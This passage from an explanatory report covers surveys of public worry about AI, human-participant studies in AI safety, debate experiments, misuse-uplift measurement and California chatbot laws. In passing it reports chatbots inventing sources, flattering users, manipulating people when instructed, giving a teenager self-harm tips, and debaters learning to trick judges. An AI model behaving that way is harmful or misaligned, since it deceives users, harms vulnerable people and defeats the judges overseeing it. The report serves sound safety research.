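| Work that AI only seems to speed up | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| Losing the ability to think | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Losing work or income | 18% | 4% | 14% |

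(The share for unreliability is higher than 26.7% because this classification covered the whole interview, not just the answer to the question about worries.)

A safety team should treat people's reports of problems they have experienced differently from their predictions. People who have caught a chatbot inventing sources can describe how it happened, and the company can turn their examples into tests. People who expect to lose their jobs may be right, but employment records provide more evidence about job losses than their interviews do.

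Anthropic says such interviews inform its research and help shape how it builds Claude. It also planned a follow-up study of Claude's effects on wellbeing over time. This is a sensible use of the results, but harder to trace than OpenAI's changes to a published set of rules.

### Why a larger sample can be less representative

The 80,508 people Anthropic interviewed were Claude users who chose to take part, and Anthropic acknowledges that they had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. A random sample of the world's population that large would have a margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points, but a margin of error covers only chance variation in who gets picked. It does not account for self-selection, and interviewing another million users would not correct that bias.

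Pollsters avoid the problem by using a probability sample, which means they invite people at random. They then give extra weight to groups that are less likely to respond. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a comparison of five such surveys, gives an example of what can go wrong without random selection. A poll that anyone could sign up for found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of people it had recruited at random, 3% agreed.

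A survey of users also leaves out many of the people whom AI affects. A translator can lose clients to a chatbot without ever opening one, and a job applicant may not know that software has rejected them. Anthropic's second large survey included non-users, with 51,993 Americans answering an online questionnaire in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Among respondents, 64% worried about job losses, 56% about becoming dependent on AI for thinking and 52% about misinformation. Of those who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. A company that listened only to its users would therefore underestimate how worried the public is about job losses.

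Experience with AI may reassure people, or people who are less worried may be readier to use it, and a single survey can't show which. Those who worried about dependency were also less likely than others to say that losing access to AI would seriously disrupt their lives (about a fifth, compared with a third), so worry about dependency is a poor guide to who is dependent. The survey is large and weighted to match the population, but it drew on an online panel run by the polling company YouGov, whose members choose to join. Its national margin of error of 0.6 points therefore understates the uncertainty.

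### How the question changes the answer

All five surveys that Roser compares found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap varies greatly. The table shows four of the surveys.

| US survey in 2026 | Negative | Positive | Negative answers per positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: concerned or excited | 52% | 9% | 5.8 |
| Bentley-Gallup: harm or good | nearly 40% | 9% | about 4 |
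| Annenberg: effect on the country | 42% | 17% | 2.5 |
| Quinnipiac: harm or good | 55% | 34% | 1.6 |

Much of the difference comes from how many people gave a neutral answer. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Quinnipiac's two answers account for 89% of respondents, so few people can have given a neutral one. Someone could therefore cite Quinnipiac to argue that a third of Americans are optimistic about AI, or Pew to argue that hardly any are.

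Wording matters even more for extreme risks. Only 6.7% of Claude users brought up existential risk when Anthropic asked an open question. But when Quinnipiac asked Americans in September 2026 how concerned they were that AI could threaten human survival, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned, according to Roser. Naming a danger reminds people of it, and they can express concern without giving anything up. An open question, by contrast, misses worries that people hold but don't think of at the time. Neither result shows how people would rank the threat to human survival against, say, fraud.

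Polls about government priorities share this problem. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 Americans from late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation. The survey shows which goals the public considers secondary. It can't show which of the top two should come first, because people could rate every goal as important, but the paired votes of 2023 could have shown this.

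Comparisons between countries need similar care. Ipsos's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that, on average across 32 countries, 54% of people said AI products had already changed their lives. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* shows more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Within the United States, however, daily users are less worried than other people. Rich countries differ from poor ones in much more than their use of AI, so the country figures don't show that using AI makes people afraid of it.

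### Why people use what they distrust

In a December 2025 survey by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, 77% of Americans said they used AI and 70% were concerned about its growing use, so at least 47% both used it and had this concern. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) also found that 65% of people in closely contested congressional districts had an unfavourable view of AI companies and 23% a favourable one.

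People can gain from using AI and still want the government to restrain it. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a letter gets the whole benefit of the time saved, but stopping would not make their job more secure and would hardly reduce misinformation online. High usage therefore doesn't show that the public has accepted the risks.

In an Elon University survey, people also reported mixed effects of AI on themselves. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, surveyed 1,505 US adults in May, including 1,163 users of chatbots and similar tools. Of the users, 39% said they were becoming overly dependent on AI for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. But 42% said AI had improved their critical thinking, while 8% said AI had made it worse.

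Both sets of answers are self-reports. People who say they feel dependent may only feel guilty about using a convenient tool, and 51% of users said they sometimes felt lazy. The figure for manipulation could be too low, since successful manipulation often goes unnoticed. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, people found a model instructed to manipulate them about as helpful as one without that instruction. The survey is a strong reason to test for over-reliance and manipulation, but it doesn't show how common either is.

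### Should the public's order be the companies' order?

The best argument for following public priorities is that AI companies impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Whether job losses are worse than invasions of privacy is a question of values, and engineers have no special authority on it. In the large Anthropic survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. So the public wants someone other than the companies to make these decisions, though it doesn't necessarily want to make every one itself. A consultation in which the company alone chooses what to adopt only partly meets that demand.

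The public also knows things that companies don't. In the Anthropic interviews, educators were 2.5 to 3 times more likely than average to have seen people lose the ability to think for themselves, presumably in their students. A teacher may notice that a student can't explain an essay a week after completing it with a chatbot, while the chatbot company sees only the completed essay and a satisfied student.

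Critics can object that people have no experience of rare or future dangers. The polls only partly support this objection, because most Americans say they are concerned about human survival when asked. The public is less able to identify dangers that are obscure or affect few people, such as attachment, which ranked low in 2023. But experts were not reliably better. OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update, even though Anthropic had built one in 2022.

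Opinion also changes. Pew found about two worried Americans for every enthusiastic one in 2021, and more than five for every one in 2026. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that worry about the speed of AI is growing and that young adults are driving a rise in concern about the environment and education. Party loyalties may increasingly influence the answers too. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A five-year research programme can't change direction after every poll, but a change that lasts several years, like the one Pew measured, is a good reason to review priorities.

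AI companies' own pre-release safety checks mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, while the public worries most about jobs, over-reliance on AI and misinformation. Part of the mismatch arises because these checks can stop only harms that a test of one model can detect. No such test can show how many jobs will disappear, so governments should address that worry. But a company can measure over-reliance and change its product in response, so public pressure could do the most good there.

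### Choosing a priority and setting a threshold

Once the public has made over-reliance a priority, someone still has to decide how much of it is too much. The studies of acceptable risk from self-driving cars showed that surveys are poor at producing such limits. But people can compare consequences that experts have worked out for them.

Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot on people who already have the right answer to a question. When the first version gives them wrong advice, 30 out of 100 abandon their answer. The second version asks people to explain their reasoning first, and only 15 out of 100 abandon it. But the second version is slower, and it leads 10 more people out of 100 to reject good advice. Statisticians can calculate that the company needs about 120 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 30 to 15, but not whether the protection is worth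 the delay and the rejected advice. Members of the public could discuss that tradeoff, and might well choose the slower version for medical questions and the faster one for recipes.

The explanation people receive beforehand will influence their choice, as it did in the British workshops, where support for the proposed benchmark almost doubled. An independent body should therefore write the explanation and recruit the group, including non-users and people who have already suffered the harm. The company should then publish its decision and explain any departure from the group's view. Because people can't prioritize risks they have never heard of, the company should also keep part of its safety budget for dangers that only specialists have noticed.

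## How evidence about people reaches safety decisions

Specialists mostly look for dangers with the methods they know, and in AI safety those methods seldom involve studying people. Researchers of every background say they value such studies, but many lack the time and money for them. Lawmakers have started to ask for evidence about users. Chatbot companies must report to California from 2027, but the main figure they must provide won't show whether their products are becoming safer.

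### More valued than practised

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Respondents rated how often they did various kinds of research with human participants and how much they would value doing it. In every discipline, they valued it more than they practised it. But a high rating doesn't commit a researcher to doing the work, and someone who would welcome a field study may still not give up a year to run one.

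The survey also asked how useful different methods would be for studying four risks, including the erosion of people's skills and human extinction. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated human studies 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers also rated human studies more useful, but the difference was 0.32 points smaller. Respondents saw less advantage in human studies for future risks. That makes sense for extinction, which researchers can't study directly in a trial, but they can still test parts of the problem, such as whether human overseers notice when an AI system is working against them.

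Practical barriers mattered more than doubts about the method. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4, respondents rated lack of time 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and doubts about whether the results would be useful or robust 1.2. One interviewee lost a grant and could not run a study that would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. Some human studies cost less, as the British medical trial showed, but a benchmark is also quicker and less likely to hurt a researcher's career. Some interviewees' supervisors opposed research with people, and one theorist avoided it for fear that colleagues would dismiss it as women's work.

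Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI. Sceptics of human research were probably less likely to take part, so the true divide may be wider. About 70% of respondents worked in universities, so the survey is weaker evidence about the companies that decide whether to release a model.

The paper also warns against "human-washing", which means including participants superficially to make research look valid. A company might have twenty employees chat with a model for ten minutes and then announce that it has tested the model with people. Large studies can be superficial too. OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025 measured only approval, yet it would have satisfied a rule that just required testing with people, so any such rule has to specify which outcome to measure.

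### Debates without any AI

A common objection to human studies is that models change faster than trials finish, as happened with the British medical trial. Several proposals for studying people try to answer this objection.

The earliest is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). Irving and Askell, who then worked at OpenAI, pointed out that training AI systems on people's judgements succeeds only if the judgements are good. They concentrated on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner, so the systems learn to argue honestly if judges can recognise the truth, and to use tricks if judges fall for them.

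AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters. Researchers would choose a question whose answer they know but the judge doesn't, and ask one expert to argue for the truth and another for a plausible lie. They would let the debaters practise, then record how often the judge picks the honest debater. Practice is essential because a clumsy liar would make the judge seem better at spotting lies than they are.

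Irving and Askell tested, without using any AI, whether a judge could identify the honest debater in a debate. In an informal trial about theoretical computer science, the judge chose the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater hadn't noticed. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could interrupt with questions, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. Two debates prove little, but they suggest that the format matters.

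They also suggest using teams of judges. If 11 judges make their mistakes independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 25% of the time. Adding judges therefore helps only if each judge is better than chance, so the experiment has to test whether they are.

Irving and Askell answer the objection about speed by writing, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." They add that researchers may only need to show that one debate format works better than another, not that either will work with future AI, because the comparison is more likely to carry over.

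People's biases probably change slowly, but their habits with AI change fast. In the Oxford trial, users warmed to formal chatbots within a month, and less than a year after its first trial, METR struggled to find programmers willing to work without AI. Findings about how people judge an argument should therefore stay accurate longer than findings about how much they rely on a product.

OpenAI announced the paper in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), which said the company was hiring social scientists for this work. The paper gave news feeds trained on clicks and likes as an example of AI that fails to match people's values. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a model trained partly on thumbs-up clicks.

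### Turning a slow experiment into a quick test

In Ibrahim and colleagues' method, researchers first specify what the user wants, how the user works with the model and who might get hurt. They then write down how they suspect a feature of the model shapes its behaviour and how that behaviour affects the person, and measure whether the behaviour has that effect. Finally, they choose between live participants, chat logs and simulated users, depending on cost, realism and the risk to participants.

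For example, a company may suspect that very empathetic replies lead people with depression to put off seeing a doctor. It could randomly assign consenting users to a more empathetic or a less empathetic version, each with the same advice to get help, and record when they make an appointment. If the experiment confirms the link, the company can measure how often each later model gives such replies without repeating the trial. Ibrahim and colleagues address the problem of speed in this way, by using a human study to validate an automated test that takes minutes to run.

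The method can already be used for flattery, because experiments have shown that taking a user's side in a quarrel makes the user more certain of being right. But a plausible link between a model's behavior and its effect on people can turn out to be weak, as Google DeepMind found when it counted manipulative replies on political topics. Even a confirmed link can stop holding if a new model affects people in ways the test doesn't count. A company should therefore repeat the human study from time to time, and whenever a new model behaves very differently from those it tested.

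*Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar shortcut for chatbots that act as coaches or companions. Before release, experts or another AI model would rate whether the chatbot's replies suit the user's emotional state and let users make their own decisions. Economides and colleagues present no data and acknowledge that validating the ratings requires evidence about what happens to real users. Until someone collects that evidence, a high rating shows only that the raters approved of the replies.

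### Measuring how much a model helps someone do harm

Dangerous users present a different problem, because the model may work exactly as they wish. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want to measure "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what existing tools already allow. Their design has three conditions. In one, people work without AI but can use search engines and other ordinary resources. In another, the AI works alone. In the third, people work with the AI. The main result is

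uplift = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

If people score 10 points without the model and 25 with it, the uplift is 25 / 10, or 2.5. Testing the model alone shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on its answer. Researchers can't ask anyone to build a weapon, so they need harmless tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues want them to check that performance on one task predicts performance on similar ones.

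Behavioural scientists usually guard most carefully against false alarms, but in a test for catastrophic misuse, missing a real danger is worse. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would worry a safety team, such as a fivefold one. A result that is not statistically significant should count as evidence of safety only if the data also rule out a worrying increase.

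One of their rules needs more caution. If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. But even if the model is useless and everyone has a 5% chance of success, a study with ten people in each group has a 24% chance of producing this result. It should prompt a larger study, and perhaps a delay, but it is weak evidence that the model made the difference.

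To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting uplift from benchmark scores:

predicted uplift = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

Past human studies would supply the weights (β₁, β₂ and so on). A company could then estimate the uplift from a minor new version within hours and save human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast uplift crosses a threshold.

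There are too few studies to do this yet. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, and only five provide a ratio. Those five yield nine ratios on four tasks, far too few to estimate several weights reliably. Even with more data, the idea may fail for some tasks, since exam scores in the British medical trial were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. For now, Ibrahim and colleagues' approach is more practical because it needs one well-tested link between a behaviour and its effect rather than a history of comparable trials.

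### What official rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for such models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are law and already apply, unlike the rule on human oversight, which was postponed. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. The code requires signatories to assess their most advanced models for four named risks, including harmful manipulation, and to monitor those models after release. Suggested sources for this monitoring include user feedback and incident reports.

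The code lists human uplift studies among possible evaluation methods but lets companies choose others. A developer may therefore be able to assess manipulation with simulated users alone, although simulations overestimated how often Gemini used manipulative tactics. Companies also set their own limits for acceptable risk, as Google DeepMind does for manipulation.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) in 2024. It combines tests of the model, attempts to make the application misbehave, and field tests in which people use it normally. It comes closest of the official routes to studying people directly. But it is a research programme that puts no duty on developers, and its pilot used low-stakes tasks, such as discussing television series without giving away the plot.

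California has gone furthest in requiring operators to report evidence. Its *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referring them to a crisis service. From July 1, 2027, they must report each year how many referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports.

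The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Two companies could each have 10,000 users who express suicidal thoughts in a year. If the first detects 90% of them and the second 30%, and each sends every detected user one referral, the first reports 9,000 referrals and the second 3,000. The company with better detection then appears to have three times as many users with suicidal thoughts. California's law also limits the report to the items it lists, which do not include the number of users or the detector's error rate. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. California could make the figures much more useful by requiring operators to report their number of users and run their detectors on the same set of test conversations.

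California's law also requires operators to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. Some OpenAI employees had wanted stronger evidence before introducing similar reminders, but California did not wait for it. If teenagers and their parents consent, an operator could still test whether the reminders work by making them hourly for a random half of the teenagers and comparing the two groups' sleep and mood.

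A second law, signed on September 10, 2026, is much stricter. It imposes time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law, which OpenAI supported, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Independent auditors must check whether operators comply and send their findings to the state's attorney general, according to a California State Senate press release.

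An auditor can confirm that a chatbot stops after the permitted time, but not whether the limit helps the teenager, who might then go to bed, call a friend or open a different chatbot. The trials so far haven't shown that long use causes loneliness, so the state should also pay for a study of the limits' effects.

### A ranking with invented numbers

Even with perfect reports, a company has to decide which problem to fix first. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users have problem A, in which they waste an hour on a wrong answer, and 0.05% have problem B, a mental health crisis. A safety team gives each case of A a severity of 1 and each case of B a severity of 500, then calculates

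score = share of users affected × severity × share of cases caused by the product

| | Users affected | Severity | Score if the product causes every case | Share actually caused | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | all | 0.05 |
| Problem B | 0.05% | 500 | 0.25 | one-fifth | 0.05 |

If the product causes every case, B scores five times as high as A, although A affects 100 times as many people. But if four out of five people with B would have had the crisis without the product, the two problems score the same.

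The company needs conversation records to estimate how many users have each problem, because a trial with 1,000 participants has a 61% chance of including nobody with problem B.

To judge severity, the company has to follow up with people and find out who missed work, went to hospital or recovered within a day. But no study can establish that a crisis is 500 times as bad as a wasted hour, because that number is a value judgement. It matters as much as the cause does, since lowering it to 100 would also produce a tie. Members of the public could help set it once researchers have described what each problem does to people.

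Showing that a chatbot causes a harm requires random assignment and, if the harm is rare, a very large number of people. In the example, 5 in 10,000 users have a crisis, 4 of whom would have had it without the chatbot. A trial would need about 700,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the problem were 100 times as common and the chatbot still caused a fifth of it, about 6,700 people per group would be enough. Only the largest companies could run the bigger trial, and it would be unethical for them to expose people to a version they expected to be harmful. A more realistic plan is to test whether the chatbot causes a milder and more common warning sign, such as growing certainty about a false belief, and to study the severe cases individually.

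The share of cases that a product causes matters most when a company is deciding whether to withdraw it. When the company is choosing which problem to work on, it is more useful to estimate how much harm a fix would prevent, because a chatbot can also help people whose illness it did not cause, such as by persuading them to see a doctor. For example, if problem A accounts for 0.05 points of harm and the best fix would prevent half of it, that fix would remove 0.025 points. If problem B accounts for 0.25 points and better replies would prevent 40% of it, they would remove 0.1 points, so the company should start with B.

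### Access, consent and independence

Companies hold most of the data needed to calculate such scores, and they have a financial interest in how the scores turn out. A policy manager at a non-profit, interviewed by Bo and colleagues, complained that people trust the companies' evidence because they assume the best scientists work there. Bo and colleagues recommend that journals require authors to disclose conflicts of interest, and that non-profits act as go-betweens, giving academics access to company data under independent ethical review.

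Selective publication is another danger. Suppose a product is harmful and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting the harm. A company that runs five trials then has a 67% chance of getting at least one reassuring result, which it could publish while withholding the rest. To prevent this, Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to keep a secure register where researchers file their plans before collecting data. Access would be restricted because a plan for testing dangerous abilities can contain dangerous information.

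Access for researchers can conflict with users' privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that California's requirement to detect suicidal users may require operators to analyse conversations and perhaps keep sensitive information about mental health. Experiments also raise questions of consent. Two of Bo and colleagues' interviewees cited Facebook's study of emotional contagion, published in 2014, as an ethical failure. Facebook had changed the emotional content of users' news feeds without asking for their consent. Many companies and non-profits have no formal ethics committee that could stop such a study.

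Asking for consent makes the sample less representative, because people who agree may be less troubled or more trusting than those who refuse. A company can check for this by comparing the two groups on totals that identify nobody, such as hours of use. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest simulated users for studies that could harm participants, such as research on young people's attachment to chatbots. This avoids the harm, but the British medical trial showed that simulations are better for finding possible problems than for measuring them.

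An earlier version of California's 2026 law would have required the attorney general to set up a process for giving researchers anonymised and aggregated audit data, according to a California Legislature analysis. Researchers could use such data to see which companies follow the rules, but not what happened to a person after a particular conversation. To study that, a company could invite a random sample of adult users to let an outside team link their chats to their answers to monthly surveys. The team would file its plan in advance and analyse the data on a secure system. The company could check the results for personal information but could not block their publication.

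Good evidence may not change decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how AI companies and governments use the results of evaluations. Companies could easily fix this by listing, with each major release, the human studies they considered, the result that would have delayed the release, and what they changed because of them.
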